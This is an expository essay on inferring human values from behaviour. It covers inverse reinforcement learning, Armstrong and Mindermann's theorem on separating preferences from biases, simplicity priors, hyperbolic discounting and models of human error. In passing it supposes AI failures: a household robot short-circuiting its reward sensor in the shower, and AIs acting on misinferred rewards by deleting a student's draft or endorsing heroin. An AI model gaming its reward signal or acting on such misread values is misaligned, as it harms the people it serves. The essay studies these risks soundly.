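Researchers already knew that behaviour leaves reward functions ambiguous, but they had studied milder ambiguities. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) separates two kinds. Representational ambiguity is harmless, and includes the scale of the tea drinker's utilities or a constant added to every reward. Experimental ambiguity arises when the observer has seen the agent in too few environments. For instance, if Clara's kitchen contained only cake, seeing her eat it would show very little about her preferences, and the observer could learn more by adding salad to the fridge.

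Amin and Singh show that an observer who can choose the environments can remove the experimental kind of ambiguity with few environments. For an agent with a reward function over d states, their bound on the number of environments needed to reach accuracy ε grows in proportion to log(d/ε), so doubling the number of states adds only a fixed number of environments.

Economists face a similar problem when they infer preferences from a series of choices. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a large family of reward functions that produce the same behaviour. Roughly, if Clara gets a bonus each time she arrives home and loses it when she leaves, her best plan stays the same. The paper cites a 2021 proof that two environments with sufficiently different dynamics are enough to determine the reward up to a constant.

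These remedies work because the observer knows how the agent turns rewards into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a further ambiguity, which appears when the agent may be irrational in unknown ways. Suppose Clara stays at a hotel and orders soup. The indifferent planner then lists one more action, and the greedy reward function assigns 1 to one more action, so both readings still fit her behaviour. The theorem also assumes that the observer already knows what she would order.

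*Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information* (Armstrong, 2021) describes a carefully designed experiment that still fails to separate a person's preferences from their biases. A person bids for chocolate at an auction after the announcer mentions a random number, and the bid shifts towards that number. The bidder may suffer from anchoring, a bias towards whatever number one has just heard, or may enjoy naming prices close to that number. Similarly, someone who bids more for milk chocolate may like it better, or may prefer dark chocolate but be swayed by the pleasant word "sweet" in the description. Armstrong constructs six combinations of planner and reward that all produce the same bids.

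An experimenter could let the bidder choose the number. Someone who enjoys matching numbers should pick a low one, to get both the enjoyment and a cheap bid. Someone with the bias should pick their own valuation, or just any number. But if the bidder does pick at random, they can still be read as rational by adding a reward for picking numbers that way. Armstrong points out that this extra reward looks contrived to people because they already assume that bidders want money and have no feelings about random numbers. A program doesn't make that assumption unless somebody builds it in.

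*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) describes the difficulty without mentioning planners. It considers two possible worlds that would produce exactly the same records of a person, but where an assistant should recommend, for example, cake in one and salad in the other. Any procedure that uses only the records must behave the same way in both worlds. If it recommends cake 90% of the time, it is wrong at least 90% of the time in the world where salad is best. Whatever the percentages, it is wrong at least half the time in one of the two worlds. Longer records of the same kind don't change this.

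The paper lists three things that could break the tie: reliable statements of preference, interventions, and justified restrictions on which worlds are possible. Interventions can't help Armstrong and Mindermann's observer, who already knows how Clara would respond to every one of them. Statements help only if someone assumes they are reliable, and that assumption is itself a restriction on which worlds are possible.

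### How much an AI could lose

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the damage by regret, which is how much less reward the AI obtains than it could have if it had known the true reward function. Their bound comes from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies machines whose reward signal may be faulty. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reading. If any kind of fault is possible, the robot can't tell which reward is false, the one for showering or the one for some useful job.

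With Clara, behaviour takes the place of the faulty signal, and her planner takes the place of the fault. The proof works by reversing the reward function. Suppose the AI's policy earns a total of V under some reward function R, where the best possible total is M and the worst is m. Its regret is M − V. Under −R every total changes sign, so the best possible total is −m, the AI earns −V, and its regret is V − m. Together the two regrets come to

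(M − V) + (V − m) = M − m

so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more. If R is the reward function for which M − m is largest, this is half of the worst regret that any policy could suffer.

Suppose the AI serves Clara one dinner. R gives 1 for cake and −1 for salad, and −R does the opposite. Serving cake loses nothing under R but loses 2 under −R, and these losses are swapped for salad. Tossing a fair coin loses 1 on average under either reward function, and no other method has a better worst case.

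This is a worst case over every possible reward function, including many that no human has ever had, so it doesn't predict how badly an ordinary AI would do. But it shows that without assumptions about people, an AI that has studied Clara for years can't guarantee a better result than one that chooses by tossing a coin.

The bound was also not new. One reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, pointed out that Everitt and colleagues had already proved it. After reading the reply, the reviewer still saw little novelty in the bound and advised putting more weight on the result about simplicity. That was good advice, because few people expect to learn anything without assumptions, and other areas of machine learning usually get around theorems of this kind by preferring simple hypotheses.

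### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

Occam's razor is the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner-reward pair by its Kolmogorov complexity K. Any compatible pair must contain enough information to produce Clara's policy, and a degenerate pair contains little else, so its complexity should be close to the lowest possible.

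To make this exact, they use six basic operations:

- apply a planner to its reward function, which gives the policy
- turn a policy into the indifferent planner that always follows it
- turn a policy into the reward function that pays 1 for following it
- attach the zero reward function to a planner
- attach the greedy planner to a reward function
- negate both the planner and the reward function, where the negated planner −p treats R as p would treat −R

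These are enough to convert the sensible reading of Clara into any of the others. Applying the sensible reading's planner to its reward function gives her diet. Turning the diet into an indifferent planner and pairing it with the zero reward function gives the indifferent reading. Turning the diet into a reward function and pairing it with the greedy planner gives the greedy reading. Negating the planner and the reward function of the greedy reading gives the anti-greedy one.

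A programming language is "c-reasonable" if these conversions, and negation on its own, each lengthen the shortest program for a pair by at most c bits. The condition is necessary because someone could design a language in which the sensible pair had a one-symbol name and every other pair needed a very long program. In ordinary languages the operations are short. The greedy planner, for example, is a loop that checks each action and keeps the best.

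By Proposition 7, all three degenerate pairs are within c bits of the simplest compatible pair in a c-reasonable language. The proof is that converting the simplest compatible pair, whatever it is, into any of the three adds at most c bits. So if the simplest pair takes a million bits and c is 100, each degenerate pair takes at most 1,000,100.

Proposition 8 shows that negating both parts of any compatible pair, including the sensible one, gives another compatible pair, because the two minus signs cancel. Negating twice gives back the original, so neither pair can be more than c bits longer than the other. For Clara, the negated reading is that she dislikes salad, eats cake at home out of habit, and at work reliably picks what she likes less. An AI that gave equal weight to R and −R would calculate an average reward of zero for every action, so it would have no reason to choose one over another.

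One objection is that the tie isn't exact. Under the usual simplicity prior, a program that is k bits shorter gets 2^k times as much weight, so if the extra minus signs took 20 bits, the prior would favour the original pair by about a million to one. A reviewer of the submitted draft raised the related worry that its results meant little without an upper limit on the constant.

The objection has some force, since "comparable complexity" allows large differences in weight. But such an advantage would depend on the programming language. Engineers often write problems as quantities to minimise, and in a language whose basic search finds the minimum, the anti-greedy planner is the shorter one. It would be reckless to let an AI decide whether Clara wants salad or its opposite based on which search function the language includes.

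Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much either. K ignores running time, and the greedy reading looks slow, because its planner has to recompute what Clara would do for each available action. An appendix to the paper therefore considers measures that penalise slow programs. The indifferent planner never uses the reward function, so it runs about as fast as the policy. The greedy planner can be nearly as fast if it is allowed to inspect the reward function's code, detect that it only rewards following π, and run π directly.

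Another suggestion is to require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. This would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but it would still allow mixtures of them, such as a Clara who is indifferent at home and greedy at work.

Rohin Shah, in his introduction to Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, an informal version of the argument, cautions that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity. Practical machine learning uses regularisation, penalties that push a model towards simpler solutions during training, and the proof doesn't clearly extend to every such penalty. Shah still takes the proof as a sign that these penalties would fail too.

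### Whether sensible readings are more complex

Propositions 7 and 8 show that a reasonable pair, meaning one that agrees with human judgements about rationality, can't be much simpler than the alternatives, but it could still be equally simple. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is more complex, and not close to the minimum complexity (Conjecture 9). They argue for this informally, since a formal definition of "reasonable" would already solve most of the problem.

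Clara's two-line diet can't test the conjecture, because every reading of it is short. A real person's planner would need a lot of detail. In one experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. A sensible reading of a participant would have to include the size of the effect and the reason it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate readings include no such detail, because nobody ever makes a mistake on the indifferent and greedy readings, and everyone makes an equally bad one at every step on the anti-greedy reading.

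This shows that a sensible reading is long, but the policy is also long and already contains all those effects. The conjecture requires the sensible reading to contain a lot of information that is hard to compute from the policy.

Armstrong and Mindermann offer two reasons to think that it does. First, judgements about rationality vary. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently. People disagree about the Allais paradox, a set of choices between gambles in which many people break a standard rule of rational choice, and some change their minds when an experimenter argues with them. Even the order of questions affects what people report about their own values. A particular reading of Clara would therefore carry information about the culture, personality and recent history of whoever produced it. Second, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple rule that separates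 what people want from their mistakes, but they haven't found one that is generally accepted.

The variation is good evidence that there are many sensible readings, but weaker evidence that each of them takes a long program to describe. The shortest program for Clara's behaviour may work through something like the sensible pair. If her brain really has one process that tracks what is good for her and another that grabs the nearest cake, describing both might be the shortest way to predict her behaviour. The propositions don't rule this out. The long record of failure is some evidence that no short rule exists, but it could also mean that the rule is hard to find.

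The published reviews show that this step was always the least secure. The submitted draft had a formal theorem based on the assumption that information about a person's biases would add more than five times a certain constant to the complexity of the policy. The reviewer who had questioned the regret bound called this assumption strong and unjustified, and thought the number five contrived. The authors' explanation persuaded the reviewer to raise the score, and the later version replaces the theorem with an informal conjecture. Another reviewer complained that the paper made strong claims about human behaviour without any experiments on humans.

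Simplicity fails to single out the sensible reading whether or not the conjecture is true. If that reading takes 1000 more bits to describe than its rivals, a simplicity prior makes each rival 2^1000 times more probable. If it takes no extra bits, the prior gives it about the same probability as readings that would have an AI do nothing or do the opposite of what Clara wants. Whether the conjecture is true mainly affects how much information a programmer would have to add.

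### What kind of gap this is

The argument may seem to prove too much, because similar reasoning would suggest that physics is hopeless, and nobody concludes that. Someone could describe the history of the universe as an empty starting state followed by a single law that lists everything that ever happens, and this description would be hardly longer than the best possible theory.

Armstrong's later post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* explains why he thinks preferences differ from physical theories. He imagines a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. Any observation that counted against this theory would also count against general relativity, and an engineer could use either one to build the same satellite. Two readings of Clara can also agree on every observation, but an AI that goes beyond predicting her and maximises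 the reward function would make very different meals depending on which reading it used.

A person who drinks a lot of coffee may want it, or may wish they could wake up without it. In a more worrying example from the discussion under the post, an AI that is free to decide what counts as a mistake could conclude that people are making one by not taking heroin, since those who try it tend to behave as though they want more.

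Proposition 7 shows only that the greedy explanation of human behaviour, in which humans are always fully rational, is within c bits of the simplest. The post goes further and states that it is the simplest.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe their result as an instance of the is-ought problem, David Hume's argument that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from premises only about what is. In their version, behaviour is the "is" and the person's reward function is the "ought". The comparison fits words like "slip" and "bias", which imply a standard that Clara has failed to meet. It fits less well with the claim that Clara wants to be healthy, which looks like an ordinary fact about her psychology. Behaviour might not be enough to establish that fact even if other evidence would be.

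An appendix to the paper explores this possibility with a poker game. Alice is playing against Bob and calls, staying in the hand when she could have folded. She may want to win his money, or she may want to lose because she hopes to flatter and seduce him. Suppose she runs one of two programs. The first estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. The second estimates it from Bob's confident manner and calls if it is below 50%. Both programs call in this hand, but anyone who read her code could tell whether she was trying to win or lose.

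This works only if the variable labelled as the chance of winning really represents that chance, and the variables in a human brain aren't labelled. Still, the theorem is about policies, so it doesn't show that evidence about the brain is useless.

Armstrong himself takes a more radical view in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*. He imagines a superintelligent AI that has all the world's video feeds and predicts human behaviour perfectly, yet concludes that humans are fully rational. He writes, "It would not be wrong." He compares the split into preferences and rationality to what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance, which means treating something as an agent with beliefs and desires because this makes it easier to predict. If he is right, a program that reads Clara badly has taken a different stance from the one people take, but it hasn't missed any fact about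 her. The theorem is equally consistent with this view and with the view that Clara has real desires which her behaviour doesn't fully reveal.

### How simple the missing assumption could be

The paper ends fairly hopefully. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgements often agree. Since the theorem applies to humans as much as to machines, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions beyond a preference for simplicity. In their abstract, they describe the assumptions a program would need as "simple".

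This is hard to reconcile with their argument for Conjecture 9, in which a sensible reading involves many contingent choices that the policy doesn't determine. If those choices amount to 1000 bits, a 50-bit assumption can't specify them all.

Both claims could be true if very many readings were acceptable. Suppose the choices come to 1000 yes-or-no questions. If only one set of answers is acceptable, specifying it takes about 1000 bits. But if one set in every thousand is acceptable, a program could run through an arbitrary list of candidates and would need only about ten bits to specify where to stop. The assumption would then be short even though a typical sensible reading was long. However, some acceptable reading would then be only slightly more complex than the policy, so Armstrong and Mindermann's Conjecture 9 would be false as a claim about all sensible readings.

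The assumption could also be short because it refers to something long. For example, "Interpret Clara as her friends would" is a brief instruction that relies on her friends' judgements for the rest of the information. Those judgements are not part of Clara's policy, so a sensible interpretation of her values could be complex given only her behaviour but simple given a description of everyone around her. This fits the hope for a short meta-level specification. However, the program would have to infer what her friends think from what they say and do, which requires an assumption about them too.

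A long exchange in the comments on Armstrong's informal version is about the same issue. A commenter argues that a few obvious tests would remove most bad candidates. For example, someone who picks up a knife in the kitchen and makes a sandwich presumably did not want to stab themselves. Armstrong agrees that any particular bad reward function is easy to exclude. But he thinks a vast number would remain, many simpler than the right one, and that adding examples until only the right one was left would amount to writing it by hand. The commenter replies that each test removes large groups of candidates at once.

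Neither of them knows what share of the surviving readings would be acceptable, and the answer depends on what the AI will do. If it only serves Clara's dinner, a reading that puts 60% of the weight on her health and one that puts 70% on it will probably lead to the same meal. An AI that reorganised her life without further correction might turn the same small difference into a large one.

Recent work gives some idea of what an observer can learn about a person's preferences under different assumptions. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* assumes only that a person's average shortfall from the best possible choices shrinks towards zero as they learn. In general, this assumption lets an observer infer which action the person prefers in each situation, but nothing else about their preferences. The observer would learn what Clara likes best at home but not how much worse the alternatives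 are, which an AI would need to know if it had to trade one meal against another. Under Boltzmann rationality, the noisy-choice rule from the tea example, the paper can also limit the error in the estimate of the whole reward function. But a perfect Boltzmann chooser has to know exactly how good each option is, and the paper acknowledges that real people don't.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) accepts Armstrong and Mindermann's result and proposes collecting behaviour on tasks where researchers already know the reward or can label it. These labels, together with the assumption that people make similar mistakes on other tasks, serve as a normative assumption.

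An assumption about the planner can be useful without being perfect. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites experiments in which a wrong model of human behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward, and the errors shrank as the model became more accurate. If that holds for people like Clara, a program could start with a rough account of human error and improve it, although we could never tell from her behaviour alone that the account was good enough.

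## How much the program must say about human error

A program that infers Clara's values from her behaviour needs some account of her mistakes, and each detail in that account makes the program longer.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano isolated this difficulty in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015). He imagined a program with unlimited computing power and a table of everything a person would do after any sequence of observations. The easy goal inference problem is to use this table to work out a reasonable approximation of what the person wants. It is "easy" only because these assumptions remove the practical obstacles. Christiano considered the problem wide open and thought it would remain very hard even if the person were only making simple decisions in a toy world.

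Predicting behaviour better doesn't solve the problem, since an AI that copied Clara perfectly would repeat her mistakes, just as one that copied Ben would pick up the wrong can. Christiano therefore treats modelling mistakes as the main part of the problem. He says standard machine learning techniques can't learn such a model, because they score a model only by how well it predicts.

Christiano also doubts that a model of human imperfection is any easier to write than a complete model of human behaviour. This is plausible if the model of imperfection is complete, since combining it with a person's goals would predict everything the person does. But a program might need only a partial model. Christiano grants that a simple error model is good enough in narrow domains where people act almost rationally, such as driving from one place to another, though probably not for designing a city. The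 program's length therefore depends on how much of the error model it can leave out.

### A preference that reverses

Many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days. When the 30 days have passed, some of them take the $100 at once instead of waiting one more day. Hyperbolic discounting is a standard model of this pattern. In its simplest form,

value = reward / (1 + delay)

Suppose cake gives Clara a reward of 10 as soon as she eats it, while salad gives her 15 one step later, when she notices how well she feels.

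| When she chooses | Value of cake | Value of salad | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| at the table | 10 / 1 = 10 | 15 / 2 = 7.5 | cake |
| one step ahead | 10 / 2 = 5 | 15 / 3 = 5 | either |
| two steps ahead | 10 / 3 = 3.33 | 15 / 4 = 3.75 | salad |
| five steps ahead | 10 / 6 = 1.67 | 15 / 7 = 2.14 | salad |

Someone who discounts consistently multiplies the value of a reward by the same factor γ for each step of delay. They prefer the salad whenever 15γ is more than 10, however far away the meal is, because a longer wait shrinks both values in the same proportion. Clara's choice at the table implies that γ is below 2/3, but her order five steps ahead implies that it is above 2/3.

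A program that assumes consistent choice has to treat one of these choices as noise. If it ignores delay, it infers Clara's preference only from how often she picks each dish. Suppose its data contain three choices at the table for every order she places in advance. Then she picks cake 75% of the time, and under the exponential choice rule with β = 1, the program infers that she values cake more than salad by ln 3, or about 1.10. If she started ordering most of her meals in advance, it would infer that she prefers salad, even though her tastes hadn't changed.

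A program that estimates γ and β together does no better. Its best fit has γ close to zero, meaning that Clara cares about almost nothing beyond the present moment, and β very large. With these values, the program predicts that she will almost certainly choose cake at the table but will choose at random when she orders in advance, although she orders salad every time. The fit also barely constrains how much she values salad, because the program multiplies that value by a number close to zero.

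A program given the right discounting formula could learn a lot from the same behaviour. Clara is indifferent one step ahead, when the formula discounts the cake to half its reward and the salad to a third, so the salad's reward must be 1.5 times the cake's. But this assumes that the rewards in the formula are her values and that the discounting distorts them, which the reversal doesn't establish.

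The assumption seems right for cake, but less obviously right for a man who plans to spend Saturday on a tax return that isn't due for months and goes to the beach with friends instead. The same numbers could describe him, yet many people would say that he really valued the beach and that his plan came from a misplaced sense of duty. Either being close to a pleasure or being far from it might distort judgement.

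Further behaviour doesn't settle this. If Clara locks the cake away in the morning, she shows that her morning self wants to restrain her evening self, but her evening self may want to break the lock. The factor 1 / (1 + delay) predicts both preferences, so calling one of them mistaken requires a normative assumption.

### Biases written by hand

According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), researchers have tried to make models of human behaviour less wrong either by adding detail by hand or by learning the model from data.

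In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) wrote hyperbolic discounting and false beliefs into a program by hand. Their agents walk around a small grid of streets with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store. Alice takes the shortest route towards the café, but it passes a donut store and she goes in. The paper calls her Naive because she doesn't foresee that she will give in to temptation. Beth, whom the paper calls Sophisticated, has similar tastes but foresees the temptation and takes a longer route to avoid it.

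The program starts with a range of possible utilities, beliefs, discount rates and noise levels, and estimates all of them together from the route. It infers from Alice's walk that she is either very erratic or Naive. If she is Naive, she must prefer the café to the donut store, because she set out for it, but not by enough to resist the donuts. If the noodle shop is closed, another possible explanation for Beth's detour is that she was heading there without knowing it was closed.

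In one test, an agent ate at the donut store twice and at the café once. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café. A version that didn't allow for time inconsistency in the agent inferred a preference for donuts and could account for the café visit only as noise. The researchers showed the same three trips to 50 people, and 54% said the agent preferred the café.

The match is encouraging but weaker than it looks. The margin of error on the 54% was 7 points, so the people may have been evenly split. The experiment also tested only whether the program agreed with ordinary opinion about what counts as giving in to temptation. Evans and colleagues named finding another standard of correctness as a priority.

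Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan found in *Human irrationality* (2021) that a demonstrator with a known irrationality can even reveal more about a reward function than an optimal one. For example, if Alice had walked past the donuts into the café, her route would have shown only that she liked the café more. Because she gave in to the donuts, her route also puts an upper limit on how much more she liked it.

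### Biases learned from data

A program that assumes the wrong bias can do a lot of damage. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline, having underestimated the work. A program that accounted only for hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing late into the night, and delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

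Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the planner instead of assuming one. They simulated people moving around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. The twelve kinds of simulated person came from six types of planner, each with and without random noise: optimal, Naive hyperbolic discounter, Sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, short-sighted, overconfident and underconfident. A neural network served as the learned planner and received 8000 demonstrations for each kind of person.

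In one version, the researchers gave the network the true rewards for 7000 of the demonstrations, so it could learn the planner from these and then infer the rewards in the other 1000. In another, they gave it no true rewards. They first trained it to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusted the planner and the inferred rewards together. They scored each method by planning optimally with the inferred rewards and measuring what share of the maximum possible true reward this earned.

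The average score was 67.0% when the method assumed an optimal person and 79.7% when it assumed a Boltzmann-rational one. The learned planners scored 89.5% with some known rewards and 86.4% without. But when the simulated person was optimal, an exact planning algorithm scored 98.1%, against 86.9% for the network trained on known rewards. Shah and colleagues concluded that the network's imprecision as a planner lowered the score by more than learning the biases raised it. However, the exact algorithm scored only 8.7% when the person was Boltzmann-rational.

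An appendix to the paper also reports how well each method predicted the person's moves after the researchers had rearranged the walls. These are the results for the optimal person:

| Method | Share of possible reward earned | Moves predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planning algorithm | 98.1% | 25.7% |
| Learned planner that began as an optimal one | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Learned planner with no such start | 2.6% | 72.4% |

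The best predictor was nearly useless for finding out what the person wanted. Many squares have several equally good moves, which makes high accuracy difficult for any method, but that doesn't explain why the order of the methods is reversed. Without the optimal start, the network evidently found a combination of planner and rewards that reproduced the moves, but the rewards were useless with a different planner. This is a small experimental example of Christiano's point about prediction.

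So the learned methods still relied on assumptions that the programmers supplied. One is that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. The paper calls this assumption strong because people may use special rules of thumb in each domain. The programmers also had to assume either that the person is close to optimal or that someone already knows the rewards for some tasks. The paper tested the methods only on simulated people.

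Better engineering has since removed much of the imprecision. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) skips the planner and trains a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, using examples whose rewards are known. The method comes close to the highest possible score on the benchmark from Shah and colleagues. It can also learn from behaviour that isn't an attempt to achieve the goal, such as pointing. However, it needs a known reward for every training example. Researchers can supply one for a robot that has to reach a target, but nobody has a record of people's true values.

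### What a slightly wrong model costs

Any practical model of human error will be somewhat wrong, so it matters whether small errors in the model lead to small errors in the inferred values. Theorists gave conflicting answers between 2022 and 2024.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves a discouraging result and a hopeful one. The discouraging result is that, in tasks with continuous actions such as steering, for any model of human behaviour and any set of observations, there could be a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts in every situation, but whose inferred reward function is badly wrong. The proof constructs this person by placing a bias at exactly the actions that the observer happened to record. Hong and colleagues consider this coincidence unlikely in practice.

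Their hopeful result depends on an assumption called log-concavity. Roughly, it means that if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, a higher reward for chocolate never makes them switch to vanilla. The expected squared error in the reward is then at most

(2 / c) × (average divergence between the model and the person)

where c is a positive constant that measures how strongly log-concavity holds, and the divergence measures how far apart the two sets of choice probabilities are. Halving the divergence halves the limit on the error. But the assumption can fail even in simple cases, and the paper gives a navigation task in which it does.

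They also tested the idea on people. Ten volunteers played a version of Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The volunteers tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers inferred the pad's position using a series of models, from a nearly perfect pilot to a close imitation of the volunteers. The error in the inferred position shrank steadily as the models became more like the volunteers. This is useful evidence, but the unknown reward was a single number, the pad's position, and the researchers could build the more realistic models only because they knew where the volunteers were trying to land.

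Skalse and Abate (2024) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They object to Hong and colleagues' use of the distance between reward parameters, because two reward functions can be close on that measure and still rank all policies in opposite orders. Their own measure runs from 0, when two reward functions rank every policy identically, to 1, when the rankings are opposite. They prove that if a standard model is even slightly wrong about the discount factor γ or about how actions lead to outcomes, the error is not guaranteed to be below 0.5.

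Suppose Clara gets a reward of 900 when she enters a certain room and loses 1000 when she leaves it one step later, and her true discount factor γ is 0.90. The visit is then worth 900 − 0.90 × 1000 = 0 to her, so she acts as though the room didn't matter. An observer who believes that γ is 0.91 would expect her to avoid the room, since 900 − 0.91 × 1000 = −10. To explain why she doesn't, the observer infers that the entry reward is 910. An AI that planned with this reward function and the true γ would value each visit at 910 − 900 = 10. If a meal is worth about 1, the AI would send her in and out of the room all day.

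Real people probably don't have huge rewards that almost cancel. Skalse and Abate accept that a program might avoid the problem by excluding such reward functions, but it would then be assuming that the true reward function isn't one of them, which could be wrong. Their theorems show that closeness to human behaviour is not enough for a guarantee, but leave open whether a typical small error is disastrous. The results from Lunar Lander suggest that it often isn't.

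A wrong β is harmless if it is positive and the person follows the exponential choice rule, because it only rescales the rewards, as in the tea example. Systematic biases are worse. *Supervised Reward Inference* reports an earlier theorem that a program assuming this rule finds the best policy only if people take the best action more often than any other. Clara's choices at the table don't meet this condition, at least if salad is best for her.

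The 2024 analysis left open what happens with hyperbolic discounting. Later that year, *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) showed that inverse reinforcement learning generally can't recover enough of the reward function to identify the best policy for people who discount hyperbolically. A more accurate error model wouldn't remove this limit, because the missing information isn't in their behaviour.

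### Testing for a bias

A program might try to learn which biases a person has. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study when this is possible. Their simulated user repeatedly picks one of several options and learns from the results how often each succeeds. An observer sees the choices but not the results.

Suppose the user remembers half of all failures as successes. An option that succeeds 60% of the time then seems to succeed 80% of the time, and one that succeeds 20% of the time seems to succeed 60%. This user behaves exactly like a user with an accurate memory whose options succeed 80% and 60% of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that no observer can tell the two users apart, however long they watch.

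Confirmation bias is different because it depends on what the user already believes. The more confident users are in an option, the more readily they dismiss its failures. The paper proves that they may stay with an inferior option for ever. An observer can test for this by secretly making the favourite option fail many times in a row, since a biased user will keep choosing it when an accurate user would give up. The paper leaves open whether an observer could detect confirmation bias just by watching.

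The test is clever, but it only chooses between two models the researchers had already written. It can identify which clause of a program's error model applies to a user, but it can't supply a missing one. It also requires an AI to make things go wrong for people on purpose, which they might reasonably resent.

### Values that nobody acts on

Even a perfect error model would apply only to what people do, and people care about much more than they can act on. De Font-Reaulx calls this the value generalization problem. If an AI correctly learned every value that Ben's behaviour reveals, it would still know only a small part of his values and would have to predict the rest.

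Statistics can help where there are precedents. Spotify, for example, predicts which unfamiliar bands a listener will like from the tastes of people with similar habits. De Font-Reaulx thinks this method fails for choices that depend heavily on one person's circumstances, and for events that have never happened to anybody, such as a new kind of catastrophe. The problem also grows with the power of the AI. A program that can reshape a city must infer what people think about a very large number of possible cities, which is harder than inferring which song they want to hear next.

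His solution is to infer values from other values, as in the case of the scorpion in the bedroom. He gives the example of Miriam, who gets a flu vaccine because she doesn't want flu. In his formula, the value of an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + the sum of Impact(o, x) over every outcome x that o affects

Here r(o) is the value o has for its own sake, and Impact(o, x) is how much o changes the expected value from x, according to the person's beliefs. Suppose Miriam rates having flu at −100 and not having it at 0, and believes the vaccine cuts her risk from 10% to 4%. The impact is −4 − (−10) = 6. If she rates the sore arm at −2, she values being vaccinated at −2 + 6 = 4.

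Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning might infer that Miriam finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself. It could then recommend the vaccine to her even if she were immune, and it would have no basis for predicting that she would wear a mask in flu season. With the formula, a program could predict both cases correctly from the same observation, once it had guessed why she went to the clinic.

This is a real gain, and it suggests that values are easier to predict than they look in a long list. But it requires people's values to have a rational structure, in which they value a means according to how much they expect it to help with their ends. De Font-Reaulx cites a large body of neuroscience to support the claim that they do. However, the structure can be common without being reliable. By the formula, Clara should value the salad at 15, the full value of the good feeling that follows it,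 but at the table she values it at only 7.5. A program could add discounting to the formula, but her values would then depend on when the program measured them, and so would every value it inferred from them.

False beliefs cause a similar problem, because the formula uses the person's own beliefs. For the misinformed smoker, De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether an AI should use the value that follows from the smoker's false beliefs or the one the smoker would have with accurate beliefs. The formula also needs a list of the things people value for their own sake. The vaccine, the mask and the scorpion can be left off this list because the formula can derive how people value them. But someone who loves a new kind of music usually doesn't love it as a means to anything, so reasoning from how they value health or safety wouldn't have predicted it.

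### How long the list would get

If each bias needs its own clause, the error model grows with the number of biases. Evans and colleagues published a simplified version of their agent in about twenty lines of code. Hyperbolic discounting adds one factor, 1 / (1 + k × delay), where k sets how steeply the person discounts, and a counter that raises the delay by one for each imagined step. Resetting the counter to zero in one place would turn the Naive agent into a Sophisticated one.

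Nobody knows how many biases people have, but suppose there are 200 and each takes five lines. That makes 1000 lines, or about 40 kilobytes at 40 characters a line, which a person could still read and check. The program wouldn't need to store how strong each bias is in each person, because once it had the clause for a bias, it could estimate numbers like k from behaviour.

The line count rises quickly if biases interact. Two hundred biases form 19,900 pairs, and if one pair in ten needs a five-line clause, the program gains about 10,000 lines. The program also has to specify when each bias applies, since the effect of an irrelevant number on people's judgments seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. With enough such conditions, the error model approaches the complete model of human behaviour that Christiano had in mind.

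The normative part could be much shorter than the descriptive part. The program has to classify each of the 200 patterns as a mistake or not, which takes only 25 bytes if the answer for each pattern is always the same. But the answer probably varies from case to case. Clara's cake and the day at the beach follow the same formula, yet most people would judge them differently.

A single principle might replace the list. Shah and colleagues mention the idea that many biases are shortcuts that let people reach fairly good decisions without too much thought. The program could then use one clause to model people as doing the best they can with limited computation, and count as a mistake whatever they would do differently if their computation were unlimited. This would explain Ben's behaviour quite well. Reading every label in a shop takes effort, so he reads few of them and occasionally buys anchovies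 by mistake.

Limited computation explains Clara less well. Shah and colleagues modelled it as a short planning horizon. If Clara considers only the present step, the model correctly predicts that she takes the cake at the table. But five steps earlier, she sees neither the cake nor the salad, so she has no reason to order the salad. To reproduce her switch from salad to cake, the program also needs an account of how people judge distant rewards they can't think through. More thought might not help, because people can deliberate at length over a piece of cake and still eat it.

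Work on this principle is still at an early stage. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) tries to infer biases from behaviour using a model of limited attention, which is narrower than a general theory of limited thought. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* lists models of people's bounded rationality as a goal for later research. Such a model has to specify which mental operations a person can perform and how much effort each one takes. These are facts about the human brain, and writing them down could take as many lines as the list of biases they were meant to replace.

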